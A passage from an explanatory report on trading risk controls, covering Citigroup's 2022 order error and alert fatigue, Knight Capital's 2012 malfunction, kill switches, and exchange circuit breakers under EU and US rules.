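The hard blocks did stop $248 billion in sales. But the $24.6 billion still active at 09:10 was more than 400 times what the trader had meant to sell, and the completed sales were 24 times the intended amount. The trader had chosen an algorithm that works over a whole day, and a faster one could have sold far more before 09:07. The trader found the mistake while checking the colleague's booking, and without that check the selling might have gone on longer.

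Citigroup sold about $100 million of shares a minute on average. At that rate, the covering desk would have prevented more than $1 billion of sales if it had acted on the first alerts and had the orders cancelled by 08:59. Apart from the override itself, this delay was the biggest failure of human oversight that morning.

### Why traders click through warnings

The intended basket of $58 million was below the $100 million soft limit, and no order in it could have come near the $50 million soft limit for a single stock. Entered correctly, it would have triggered no warnings about value. A list of 711 warnings should therefore have alarmed the trader, but traders on this desk were used to closing pop-ups.

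In November 2020 a Delta One trader at Citigroup dismissed a warning in PTE about price limits. The trader later indicated that traders often saw this pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This time the warning mattered because a software update had wrongly applied limits to the orders, and Citigroup made a small loss. A few months earlier, internal auditors had found that nobody in the European business checked whether traders were right to override soft blocks in PTE. Management therefore had little chance of noticing that the warnings had become routine.

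This is alert fatigue: people stop paying attention to warnings when most of them turn out not to matter. Simple arithmetic explains why it is hard to avoid. Leaver (2017), in *Human Factors in Financial Trading*, found that about 1% of trades at a medium-sized commodity trading firm contained an error. Suppose a desk with that error rate enters 1,000 orders, and its soft blocks flag 80% of the wrong ones and 20% of the correct ones:

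- 8 of the 10 wrong orders produce a warning.
- 198 of the 990 correct orders also produce a warning.
- Only 8 of the 206 warnings, about 4%, are justified.

A trader on this desk soon learns that clicking "override" is almost always right. If the firm raises the thresholds so that only 2% of correct orders trigger a warning, the system may flag 6 of the 10 errors instead of 8. But traders would then see only about 26 warnings, and almost one in four would be justified. The looser setting could well prevent more errors, because traders would have a reason to read the warnings.

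*Reducing number entry errors* describes a slip as entering a number wrongly despite knowing the right one. The Citigroup trader's error fits this description, since the trader entered the right number, 58 million, in the wrong field. Skilled users are more likely to miss their own slips because they pay less attention to routine results.

The best field evidence from trading concerns how people catch errors in general. *Near misses in financial trading* (Leaver, Griffiths and Reader, 2018) examines 1,000 errors that staff at a commodity firm reported themselves and that someone had caught before they cost money. Slips and lapses contributed to 52% of the errors, and problems with screens and software to 21%. Teamwork helped to catch 65%, and situation awareness, which means noticing and understanding what is going on, helped to catch 46%. In some cases, both helped.

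These figures suggest that questions from colleagues are a valuable safeguard, and the Citigroup trader did find the error while checking a colleague's work. But the study covers one firm, where Leaver also worked, and could include only errors that somebody noticed and reported. It does not show how often traders dismiss a justified warning.

Hospitals, whose software also interrupts skilled people with warnings about orders, come closer to measuring that. *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot randomised trial of alerts about prescriptions for blood thinners. The 134 prescribers in the trial received 243 alerts and changed the order after 83 of them (34%). The researchers considered this a high response and attributed it to careful design, user testing and a decision to warn only where there was clear agreement on the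 right prescription. The other 66% may include orders that prescribers had good reasons to keep.

The mechanism probably applies to trading too, but the percentage does not. A prescriber in the trial received an alert about one drug for one patient. Citigroup's trader received hundreds of warnings at once while trying to hedge a client's trade in a moving market, and dismissed them all with one click. A long list of warnings shown under time pressure should be less effective than a single well-chosen alert.

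Some displays help without interrupting anyone. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* examined 2,558,746 hospital orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the screen showed the patient's photograph. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found that in a children's hospital system, a photograph on the screen was associated with 40% lower odds that staff withdrew an order and entered it again, a common sign of a wrong-patient error. Neither study randomly assigned the photographs, so other differences between patients may explain part of the effect.

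The equivalent for a trader might be the order's total value, shown in large figures beside the desk's usual order size. This display would have to be hard to miss, because PTE already showed the correct total in several places and the trader looked elsewhere.

The trader's reliance on one calculated field also resembles automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine even when other evidence contradicts it. But the field happened to show the number the trader expected, and people tend to accept information that confirms their expectations, whatever its source. The notices don't contain enough information to distinguish between the two explanations.

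*Humans in charge of trading robots*, by Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues, offers some indirect evidence from a laboratory market in which participants could start, stop and replace trading robots while also trading by hand. The University of Melbourne's summary, *Human-robot interaction in financial markets*, reports that price bubbles were as large and as frequent as in sessions without robots, and that early trading also had flash crashes and sudden price surges, which did not occur when people traded only by hand. Being able to stop a robot evidently did not prevent these crashes. Participants may have trusted the robots too much, but they may also have been inexperienced or too slow. Professional traders have more practice, but their algorithms are also faster.

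### Whether ESMA's advice would have helped

ESMA's 2026 briefing recommends that a trader should have to take an active step to override a soft block, such as re-entering the order's details or revising some of its fields. If one trader triggers several soft blocks, monitoring staff should receive an alert and check for unusual activity. Firms should also write down what happens after repeated triggers. These steps address the weaknesses in PTE quite directly.

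Active input might have stopped the Citigroup order, depending on what PTE required the trader to type. If it had required the quantity, the trader would probably have typed 58 million again. If it had required the total value in dollars, the trader would also have typed 58 million, but PTE could have compared this with its own total of $196 billion and blocked the order. That comparison requires a working price, which the soft block on the basket did not have that morning, although the confirmation screen a moment later did show a total. A safer design would disable the override whenever the system cannot calculate the basket's total value.

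The number of warnings is also a problem. The PRA counted 711, of which 646 were soft. If the trader had needed ten seconds to deal with each soft warning, clearing them would have taken almost two hours, and cancelling the basket would have been the obvious choice. But a desk that regularly trades baskets of several hundred shares would find this unworkable and would ask for a single response to the whole list. A single response is reasonable if the list begins with the most serious warning, which in this case was the one about the basket's total value.

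An alert to monitoring staff would have come too late to prevent the first sales. CitiSmart started selling at 08:56:40, less than a minute after the pop-up appeared, and ESMA does not ask for monitoring staff to approve an override before the order goes out. The alert could still have prevented several minutes of selling if someone had acted on it. But the covering desk already had 284 alerts and had escalated none of them, so one more might have made no difference, although a single message that a trader had just overridden 646 warnings would have been easier to interpret than hundreds of separate alerts.

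Citigroup had the same problem in 2018. Its monitoring screen listed alerts without ranking them by size, and staff dealt with them one after another. They noticed a rejected sell order only after the closing auction had ended. By then Citigroup had bought two million shares without the matching sale, which cost it $2.7 million.

ESMA wants firms to record how often each control is triggered. Such a record would have shown how common the pop-ups were, but a count of overrides would be more useful. If traders override a particular warning 99% of the time, the threshold is probably wrong or nobody is reading the warning, and a firm that counts overrides can find this out long before an accident.

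ESMA also expects a hard limit on parent orders, but it is unclear what counts as the parent order in a basket. The FCA describes each of the 349 share orders as a parent order, and Citigroup had a hard limit of $2 billion on those. The PRA describes the basket itself as the parent, which would call for a limit on the total. A firm that follows the FCA's usage could comply with ESMA's advice and still lack a hard limit on the total, which is the gap that let this order through.

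On 13 May 2022, Citigroup introduced a hard block at $4 billion for the whole basket. It also added the missing block based on daily trading volume, and it had already cut the limit for each share to $250 million. These changes would have stopped the order of 2 May, but $4 billion is still 69 times the $58 million that the trader meant to sell. A basket entered at 20 times its intended size, or $1.16 billion, may pass all the hard limits, and then only a warning that the trader can override could stop it before trading begins.

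## Live monitoring and kill switches

When a faulty algorithm gets past a firm's limits, someone has to notice it and switch it off. EU law gives firms five seconds to produce an alert but sets no deadline for deciding how to respond, which can take far longer. In 2012 the American broker Knight Capital kept sending faulty orders for about 45 minutes, although senior staff saw unusual positions building as soon as the market opened.

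### What the watchers have to do

Article 16 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its trading in real time whenever it is sending orders to a venue, including clients' orders sent under the firm's trading code. Staff look for signs of disorderly trading, and they have to look across every market and type of product the firm trades. For example, a desk's futures orders might look normal while the algorithm that should hedge them is trading shares in the wrong direction.

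Both the trader and independent risk staff must monitor the algorithm. The trader knows what it is supposed to do, and the risk staff have less reason to hope that a loss will reverse itself. A firm may hire an outside company as the independent monitor if it does not answer to the trader and can challenge the trader's decisions. RTS 6 also requires risk and compliance staff to have the skills to follow up alerts and enough authority to confront a desk whose trading is causing disorder.

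The firm's systems must generate an alert within five seconds of the event, but nobody has to read it within that time. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", which, according to one of the recitals explaining the regulation's purpose, depends on a reasonable level of efficiency and expense. A firm whose alert appears after four seconds and whose staff respond after twenty minutes has met the only numerical deadline. Article 16 also requires a timely response, so a supervisor could still argue that the firm acted too slowly, but would have to show what a reasonable firm could have done.

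According to ESMA, a firm may respond to an alert by stopping an algorithm in one instrument, in one market or for one client. It may also stop the algorithm everywhere, cancel orders or leave the market entirely. ESMA wants the written procedures for repeated warnings to cover events such as a tripped throttle as well, with responses proportionate to the potential disruption. Such procedures leave the person monitoring trading with fewer decisions to make under pressure.

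Regulators, exchanges, clearing firms and the brokers that provide access sometimes notice a problem before the trading firm does, so they must be able to reach its monitoring staff at all times. The firm must periodically test its contact channels, including those for use outside trading hours.

### Checking completed trades

Pre-trade limits rely on the firm's own record of its trading, which may be wrong. Suppose a firm's system loses some of the messages that confirm its purchases. The firm has bought 60,000 shares, but its log shows 10,000, and every limit on its total position uses the lower figure.

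Article 17 of RTS 6, on post-trade controls, is designed to catch this. The firm must compare its logs with the records of its trading venues, brokers and clearing firms, in real time if they supply the information in real time. It must also assess its market and credit risk continuously and be able to calculate its current exposure, including that of each trader and client. For derivatives, it must set limits on its long and short positions and on the overall position of a strategy.

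These controls cannot prevent the first bad trades. When one is triggered, the firm must act appropriately, which may mean adjusting or shutting down the algorithm, or withdrawing from the market in an orderly way. Both the trader and the risk control function have to watch the results, so each needs to know who is expected to act. In its 2025 review, the FCA found firms where ownership of pre-trade and post-trade controls was "poorly defined and not documented", according to Global Trading's *FCA flags gaps in algo governance, testing and surveillance*.

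Surveillance for market manipulation is slower than live monitoring. RTS 6 generally requires manipulation alerts by the start of the next trading day, which is too late to stop an algorithm that is losing money.

### How a kill switch works

Article 12 requires a firm to have an emergency way of withdrawing its open orders at once, whether that means a single order at one venue or every order at every venue where it trades. EU law calls this kill functionality. The firm must also know which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without this information, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

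Suppose the imaginary firm from earlier has 3,000 open orders at five venues when one of its algorithms starts buying far too much. An alert appears, an exchange calls or an automatic limit trips. Someone then has to decide how much to stop. RTS 6 does not specify who, but it does require the firm to have a policy on using the kill switch. Compliance staff must either have access to the switch or always be able to contact someone who does.

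A well-designed kill switch first blocks the algorithm's new orders at the gateway, then cancels the orders already at the exchanges. Article 12 of RTS 6 mentions only cancellation, but an algorithm whose orders are cancelled may immediately send replacements. The duty to be able to turn the algorithm off comes from other parts of RTS 6, on testing and business continuity.

The firm has to cancel its orders at each exchange separately, because no single message clears them from every exchange. Cancelling its 3,000 orders one at a time takes 30 seconds if its message limit is 100 a second. If each exchange accepts one command to cancel all of a member's orders, the firm needs only five messages, one for each exchange. A spare connection also helps, since the faulty algorithm may have clogged the usual one.

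Some orders will still trade after a firm tries to cancel them and closes its gateway. A cancellation can arrive just after a seller has accepted the order, and an order may already have been on its way to the exchange when the gateway closed. Staff should wait for each venue to confirm what it has cancelled and then reconcile the confirmations with completed trades, because a screen showing no open orders may be wrong until they have done so.

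The firm also keeps whatever the algorithm has bought. If that is 200,000 shares, the firm loses €200,000 for every euro the price falls, even though the switch worked. Pressing the switch can leave the firm more exposed. If the firm has sold futures to a client and bought only half of the matching shares, cancelling the remaining purchases leaves half of the futures position unhedged.

For this reason RTS 6 requires firms to have alternative arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions, and to be able to shut down without causing disorderly trading. The firm might keep a separate manual system or an arrangement with another broker, so that it can complete the hedge while the algorithm is off.

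A switch also has to work when the systems around it are overloaded. The annual stress test must cover the kill functionality and includes a run at twice the highest number of messages the firm handled in the previous six months. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to think about retesting whenever they change the switch's logic.

### Switches at the exchange

A firm's switch may fail along with the rest of its systems, so exchanges need one too. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), known as RTS 7, requires trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders in three situations:

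- The member asks because it is technically unable to delete the orders itself.
- The order book contains erroneous duplicates.
- The venue or its regulator has suspended the member.

WatersTechnology's *Sense and Sensitivity* presented the kill switch as an obvious idea whose details could be worked out later. One of those details is who can have a member's orders cancelled. A venue can suspend a member at the request of its clearing member, the firm that guarantees its trades and would have to pay if it collapsed. But the list of situations in which the venue cancels orders includes only suspensions started by the venue or the regulator. A venue acting on a clearing member's request may therefore need to adopt the suspension as its own decision before it cancels the orders.

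A venue can cancel only the orders on its own book. If a faulty algorithm trades at five venues, all five have to act, and none of them can tell whether an order hedges a position elsewhere. RTS 7 therefore requires venues to set out their members' duty to operate their own kill switches. Stopping one member is also a much narrower step than halting trading in a security for everyone.

Many exchanges offer cancel-on-disconnect, which automatically removes a member's orders if its connection drops. The exchange and the member's server typically send each other short messages at regular intervals, and if these stop, the exchange assumes the connection is lost. This protects a market maker whose line fails, because its quotes would otherwise stay on the book at outdated prices that it could not change. But a brief network fault can also cancel quotes that are still good. RTS 7 includes cancel-on-disconnect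 among the functions that members must test before they connect, but does not specify when they have to use it.

Cancel-on-disconnect does not trigger by itself when an algorithm is faulty but its connection still works. Staff can trigger it deliberately by cutting the connection. No new orders can then leave, and the exchange cancels the open ones, even if the firm's own kill switch has failed.

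### What American rules require

Neither the SEC's Market Access Rule nor the principles that the CFTC adopted for futures exchanges in 2020 mention a kill switch by name. The CFTC published possible risk controls for automated trading in 2013. It later proposed Regulation AT, which would have required trading firms to be able to cancel their orders and disengage their algorithms, but withdrew the proposal in 2020. Exchanges can still offer or require a kill switch under their own rules.

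The US has no equivalent of the five-second limit either. The nearest requirement is that surveillance staff immediately receive reports of completed trades, and the rest is mostly guidance. FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 15-09* (2015) suggests that firms have a way to disable an algorithm quickly "with a minimal number of steps". It also recommends alerts and reconciliation to detect malfunctions, and closer real-time monitoring of newly installed code. FINRA warns that adopting these measures would not necessarily satisfy a firm's legal obligations.

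FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) still lists the notice as a resource, but its chapter on the Market Access Rule does not mention kill switches. The chapter recommends that brokers who provide access through several systems combine the records promptly. A 2013 list of examiners' questions for firms, apparently FINRA's, covers when they would use a kill switch and how they test it. The law-firm website Securities Lawyer 101 reproduces the list.

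A broker without a kill switch can violate the Market Access Rule, which requires controls and procedures reasonably designed to manage the risks of trading on an exchange. After the failure at Knight Capital, the SEC held that managing those risks includes knowing when to disconnect.

### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settled order in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, describes how Knight's SMARS system failed. SMARS received parent orders from other parts of the firm and sent child orders to exchanges and other venues.

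Knight had updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail investors that started on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. The update also reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once activated Power Peg.

Power Peg had originally counted the shares bought or sold and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting function to another part of the program and did not retest the remaining code. From then on, Power Peg would send child orders indefinitely if anything activated it.

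Knight installed the new code in stages from 27 July. A technician failed to copy it to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check. The flag now triggered the new programme on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

Before the market opened, starting at about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent a group of Knight staff 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These were the first warnings of the fault, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff did not generally read them when they arrived. Orders for early trading triggered the emails, and separate orders later caused the losses. Anyone who had investigated the emails would have had almost an hour and a half to find the fault before it lost Knight any money.

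When trading began at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly, but the eighth sent a rapid stream of child orders for every parent order it received. Another part of Knight's system detected that the parent orders were complete but did not send this information to SMARS.

Senior staff quickly saw large positions in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to an order. The account had a $2 million limit, but exceeding it did not block anything. The monitoring screen produced no alerts and did not display the limit, so staff had to remember it. The screen also lagged when volumes were high and gave inaccurate reports that morning. Because the account collected positions from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the large positions had come from.

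Knight relied mainly on its technology team, which looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. To try to fix the problem, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then also read the flag in the old way, so further parent orders activated Power Peg on them.

The orders stopped after about 45 minutes. By then, SMARS had turned 212 small customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. Knight had bought a net $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies and sold a net $3.15 billion in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million on these positions, which nearly bankrupted it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Others were affected too, since in 37 of the stocks the price moved by over 10% and Knight accounted for more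 than half of the trading.

Knight had a control that automatically shut down certain strategies of one trading group when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but it had nothing similar for SMARS. It did not compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, which would have revealed the fault as soon as the first parent order was complete. The SEC also found that Knight had no procedures to guide staff through a serious incident, and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system.

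### What a faster alert is worth

A simple model helps to show where the money goes:

loss = loss per minute × (minutes to detect + minutes to decide + minutes to act)

Knight's loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. The loss did not build up evenly, because it came from the positions Knight was left with, and the fault grew worse when it spread to the other servers. The SEC does not break down the 45 minutes, so the split in the first row below is invented. The other rows change one or more of the times.

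| Case | Detect | Decide | Act | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detection, slow decision | 5 min | 39 min | 1 min | $460m |
| Five-second alert, slow decision | 5 sec | 39 min | 1 min | $410m |
| Five-second alert, quick decision | 5 sec | 2 min | 1 min | $32m |
| Automatic stop | 5 sec | none | 1 sec | $1m |

The five-second alert saves $50 million, or 11% of the loss. Cutting the decision time to two minutes saves a further $378 million. The $50 million may overstate the alert's benefit, because senior staff noticed the positions around the market open. If they noticed within one minute rather than five, the alert would have saved only about $9 million.

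The loss per minute probably rises as a position grows, because a larger position is harder to sell without moving the price. If the total loss grew with the square of the time instead, the five-second alert would save about $95 million and the quick decision would leave a loss of $2 million. A fast decision would save much more than a fast alert under either assumption.

Knight's staff spent much of the decision time on diagnosis. They could have disconnected SMARS first and looked for the cause afterwards, although its customers would then have had to wait or trade elsewhere. Whether it is worth stopping first depends on the chance that the fault is real. Call that chance p, the loss per minute r, the minutes needed to investigate t and the cost of an interruption C. Stopping at once costs C whether or not there is a fault. Investigating first costs r × t + C if there is one and nothing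 if there isn't. Stopping at once is therefore cheaper on average when:

p > C ÷ (r × t + C)

Suppose an interruption costs $200,000 and an investigation takes two minutes. If a real fault would lose $10 million a minute, staff should stop trading even if they think there is only a 1% chance of a fault. If it would lose $50,000 a minute, they should investigate first unless they are at least 67% sure there is one. To use this rule, they need a reliable figure for the firm's exposure, which Knight's screen could not provide when staff needed it.

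### Automatic triggers and human ones

The table strongly supports automatic stops, but an automatic trigger also reacts to false alarms. Suppose a firm runs 100 strategies and checks each one every second, with a one-in-a-million chance that a check wrongly reports a fault. Over a full trading day in US shares, which lasts 23,400 seconds, the firm would average more than two false stops. That may be tolerable if each stop affects a single strategy in a single share, but not if each shuts down the whole firm.

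False stops are most likely when markets are volatile, because triggers based on losses, price moves or message rates respond to a real crisis as well as to a faulty program. A market maker that stops at such a time removes its quotes when other traders most need them. Suppose three firms each offer to buy 5,000 shares, at €40.00, €39.90 and €39.00. If triggers stop the first two, the next seller of 5,000 shares gets €39.00, and the sudden fall may set off triggers elsewhere. Stopping protects the first two firms, but the seller bears most of the cost.

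When a firm decides whether to stop trading, it doesn't consider the harm that stopping does to others, so it may stop too readily in a crisis. It also doesn't consider the harm that a faulty algorithm does to others, as when Knight's orders moved prices across dozens of stocks, and so it is too slow to stop.

A firm can reduce the damage by stopping in stages. It might first quote smaller sizes at wider spreads, then suspend one strategy or allow only orders that reduce its position, and cancel everything only if those steps fail. This could let a market maker keep hedging after it stops taking on new risk. The stages need careful testing, though, because the program has to identify which orders reduce risk, and at Knight the internal records were part of the problem.

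People are better at telling a crash from a broken data feed, but they may be reluctant to press the switch. They see the lost trades and angry clients at once, and they never see the loss that a correct decision prevented. A junior employee may also hesitate to overrule a profitable desk. There is little public evidence on how often such reluctance delays a shutdown, and the SEC does not attribute Knight's delay to it. Knight's staff had no rule for when to disconnect, which is enough to explain why they kept looking for the fault. Citigroup's covering desk also failed to act on its alerts in 2022, but the regulators describe problems with staffing and responsibilities more than a reluctance to act.

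A firm can make it easier to decide whether to use a kill switch by settling most of the decision in advance. Its policy might state that any monitor may stop an algorithm without permission once unexplained positions exceed $10 million, and that nobody will be penalised for a false alarm made in good faith. Regular drills would show whether staff know how to use the switch and whom to call. RTS 6 already requires firms to conduct annual tests of their business continuity arrangements, which include the kill switch policy.

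The best automatic triggers are those that a healthy system would almost never set off, even in a turbulent market. An algorithm that has bought more shares than its parent order allows is malfunctioning whatever the market conditions, so a firm loses little by stopping it without human approval. Knight's $2 million limit could have served a similar purpose. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so a trigger linked to the account with that limit would probably have tripped within seconds of the open. Unusual prices or volumes are more ambiguous, so it makes sense to alert a person unless the possible loss is too large to wait.

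Once a system has stopped sending orders, the employee who decides whether to restart it has time to find the cause of the problem and ask colleagues. Knight's engineers did not have that time. But the firm may still hold unwanted positions that are losing value, so someone else should manage those in the meantime.

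## Trading halts imposed by exchanges

Knight could have ended its accident by disconnecting one system. In other crashes no single system is at fault, because many algorithms push prices down together while each does what its owner intended. Suppose 50 firms each run an algorithm that sells €2 million of shares when an index falls by 2%. When it does, €100 million of sell orders arrive at once, which may push the index down another 2% and trigger more algorithms. Each firm's controls check only its own orders, which are well within its limits, so they don't block any of the sales.

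An exchange receives orders from all traders and can stop them all with a circuit breaker, which is a halt or price limit that covers a whole security or market. Bouveret, Haferkorn and colleagues (2022), in a working paper for ESMA, found that flash events had become more common over the previous decade. In a flash event, a price makes an unusually large move and quickly reverses, usually without important economic news.

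### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

In the best-known flash event, the Dow Jones index of large US companies was down about 9% at its lowest point, and much of the fall and recovery took less than half an hour. CFTC and SEC staff released their main findings on 30 September 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

At 2:32 p.m. the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index, to hedge shares it owned. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* reported that the firm's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. A $4.1 billion sale would usually take about five hours, but this one took 20 minutes, according to a press report summarised in Posner's *SEC/CFTC Report on Market Crash*.

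High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts, but they hold only small positions and soon resold them, often to each other. The official report found that in the 14 seconds from 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. This trading raised the volume that the fund's algorithm was following. If high-frequency traders trade the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times, volume rises by 10,000 and the algorithm sells another 900, even though no one has bought contracts to hold.

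The economist Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later studied the audit records of E-mini trades and found that the fast traders' pattern of trading did not change as prices fell. The traders' own monitoring staff would therefore have had no malfunction to detect. The French markets regulator, the AMF, found in a study of Euronext Paris that fast traders on average take more liquidity than they provide, particularly when prices are volatile. That is, they trade against other people's waiting orders more often than they leave orders for others to trade against.

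A price limit in the fund's algorithm could have prevented much of the fall. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the report's figures for 2:32 to 2:45. Investors reducing their holdings, including the fund, sold a net 80,000 contracts, while investors adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The fund accounted for about 35,000 of the sales, and without them there would have been slightly more buying than selling. It is hard to think of a limit at any other firm that would have had the same effect. US authorities later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, over fake sell orders that they said had added to the selling pressure that day.

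At 2:45:28 an automatic control at CME, the Chicago exchange that runs the E-mini market, paused trading for five seconds. The control is triggered when stop-loss orders, which become sell orders once the price falls to a chosen level, would push the price outside a set range. The exchange then stops matching orders, but traders can still enter, change or cancel them (IFM, 2011). When trading resumed, selling pressure eased, buyers returned and prices began to rise.

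CME Group (2010) credited the pause with letting traders supply the orders that led to the recovery. That conclusion serves CME's interests but has some support, because the fund's algorithm kept selling until 2:51 and prices rose anyway. But a control that triggers only at extreme prices will often come just before a rebound, whether or not it causes one, so a single episode cannot show whether the pause caused the recovery.

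The pause did not cover shares, where a second crisis began at about the same time. Many firms' systems had automatically stopped trading because prices had moved so far, which left few buyers. Some sell orders were then filled at stub quotes, the extremely low bids that market makers posted only to meet their duty to quote at all times, and a few well-known companies' shares traded at one cent. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

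Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chairman as saying that differences between exchanges made this worse. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares while its rivals carried on, so orders could go to exchanges with hardly any buyers. Benzinga's *SEC Report* notes that the market-wide circuit breakers of the time did not trigger because the lowest threshold was a 10% fall.

### American price bands and market-wide halts

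In June 2010 the SEC approved trading halts for individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10% within five minutes, all US exchanges had to stop trading it for five minutes, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). One weakness was that the halt came only after the bad trade. A single mistaken trade could also stop a healthy market.

The present system, limit up-limit down, started in 2013. It prevents trades at prices outside a band around a share's average price over the previous five minutes. *The 10th Anniversary of the Flash Crash*, from the US securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, gives band widths of 5%, 10% and 20%, with a separate formula for the cheapest shares. The 5% band applies to large companies' shares priced above $3.

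If such a share has averaged $50, no exchange may execute a trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the lowest offer to sell drops to $47.50, a 15-second countdown starts. Trading continues if, within that time, buyers take all the shares on offer at that price or the sellers withdraw them. Otherwise the exchange that lists the share halts trading on every exchange for five minutes, then normally reopens it with an auction.

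All of this is automatic except in one unusual case, when the best bid is below the band or the best offer is above it and no countdown has started. There may then be no price within the band at which anyone can trade, and staff at the listing exchange may choose to declare a halt if trading looks abnormal.

A market-wide halt begins when the S&P 500 falls by a set percentage from the previous day's close, and no official has to judge whether the fall is justified. A fall of 7% stops trading in all US shares for 15 minutes. A fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day, as Markets Media's *Stock Swoon Tests Market Structure* explained after the first halt of March 2020. The first two thresholds do not apply after 3:25 p.m.

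### Each European venue chooses its own thresholds

MiFID II requires EU trading venues to be able to halt or constrain trading when a price moves sharply within a short period, but sets no percentage threshold for the move. ESMA's *Final Report On Systematic Internaliser notification (new ITS), on the volume cap* (2025) contains draft technical standards, known as RTS 7a, that would replace RTS 7 and specify how venues should design their circuit breakers. ESMA sent the draft to the European Commission on 10 April 2025. The older rules and guidelines apply until the new standards take effect.

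Under the draft, a venue that continuously matches orders must use trading halts or price collars. It normally needs two reference prices, a static one such as the previous day's close and a dynamic one such as the average of the last five minutes' trades. Suppose a share closed at €40 and the venue allows a 10% move from the static price and 4% from the dynamic one. A sudden drop from €40 to €38 breaches only the dynamic limit, while a gradual slide to below €36 over a morning breaches only the static one.

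The halt often takes the form of an auction. An exchange representative told Markets Media that Xetra, Deutsche Börse's share-trading system, switches from continuous trading to an auction rather than suspending trading automatically. The system collects orders for a few minutes, then executes as many as possible at a single price.

| | US single shares | US whole market | EU venues |
|---|---|---|---|
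| Trigger | price stuck at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | S&P 500 down 7%, 13% or 20% | venue's own static and dynamic limits |
| Response | five-minute halt on all exchanges | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day at 20% | halt, auction or rejected orders |
| Staff decide | whether to halt if quotes lie outside the band | nothing during the fall | thresholds, and whether to override them |

Staff at European trading venues therefore have more to decide. They choose the thresholds, must be able to justify them to the regulator and would have to review their method every year. The draft would also require venues to plan for situations in which someone has to override the settings by hand to keep trading orderly. Regulators can also suspend trading themselves. The Dutch authority, the AFM (2023), distinguishes automatic circuit breakers from its power to suspend trading when some investors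 know something that others do not. Using that power requires a human judgement about information rather than price.

The weak point of trading halts is coordination between venues. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA publishes supervisory briefing on the calibration of circuit breakers* (2023) reported that venues' settings differed significantly even for the same instruments. If one venue halts a share and another does not, an algorithm may send its remaining orders to the second, where there may be few buyers. MiFID II requires an important venue that halts trading to notify its regulator, so that the authorities can decide whether other venues should also halt. That could work in a crisis lasting hours, but officials have little chance of agreeing in time during a two-minute fall.

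Outsiders will find it hard to compare how often trading venues' circuit breakers trigger. ESMA proposed that venues publish this information yearly, but dropped the idea after respondents argued that it could mislead investors or help manipulators. Existing guidelines do require venues to announce each halt immediately, as Planet Compliance notes, so a researcher willing to collect the announcements could still count the halts.

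### What the halts did on 2 May 2022

Citigroup's mistaken sale tested these arrangements. A spokesman said in BloombergQuint's *Citi’s Painful Flash Crash Highlights Risks From Algo Trades* that Nasdaq Stockholm's volatility guards halt trading in a share when it moves too far from its last price or that day's opening price, with separate thresholds for each share. According to a reposted press story, *Citigroup sales hit European stock markets with flash crash*, Nasdaq said it had used circuit breakers on large Nordic shares, including Kone and Stora Enso, and Euronext said it had temporarily suspended trading.

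The indices still fell a long way. According to Cyprus Mail's *Brief crash hits European stocks in holiday-thinned trading* (2022), Europe's broad STOXX 600 index lost a further two percentage points in about two minutes from 8:58 London time. A decision by Nasdaq's Helsinki exchange, reproduced in Finextra's *Nasdaq Helsinki fines Citigroup for fat finger incident*, later put the largest falls at about 6.5% in Denmark, 7% in Finland and 8% in Sweden. An 8% fall in the S&P 500 would have halted trading in every US share. Stockholm's safeguards applied to each share separately, so an order to sell hundreds of different shares could drag down the whole index while many of them were still within their own limits.

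Nasdaq found that prices returned to roughly their earlier levels after about seven minutes. If the fall began around 8:58, most of the recovery came before Citigroup's trader cancelled the remaining orders at 9:10. As in 2010, buyers returned while the seller's algorithm was still running. The halts may have given them time, but Citigroup's own system was also suspending most of the orders, and no public analysis separates the two effects.

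Fortune (2022) reported that the crash wiped €300 billion off share values at its worst, and that Nasdaq Stockholm saw no need to reverse the trades. Most investors' losses disappeared within minutes, but anyone whose stop-loss order sold at the bottom would still have lost money. A month later ESMA's chair, Verena Ross, said that a discussion of how circuit breakers are designed "might well be warranted", according to Euronews (2022). MNB's *ESMA puts forward expectations towards effective circuit breaker implementation* explains that ESMA issued its 2023 briefing partly in response to the crash.

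### Whether halts calm markets

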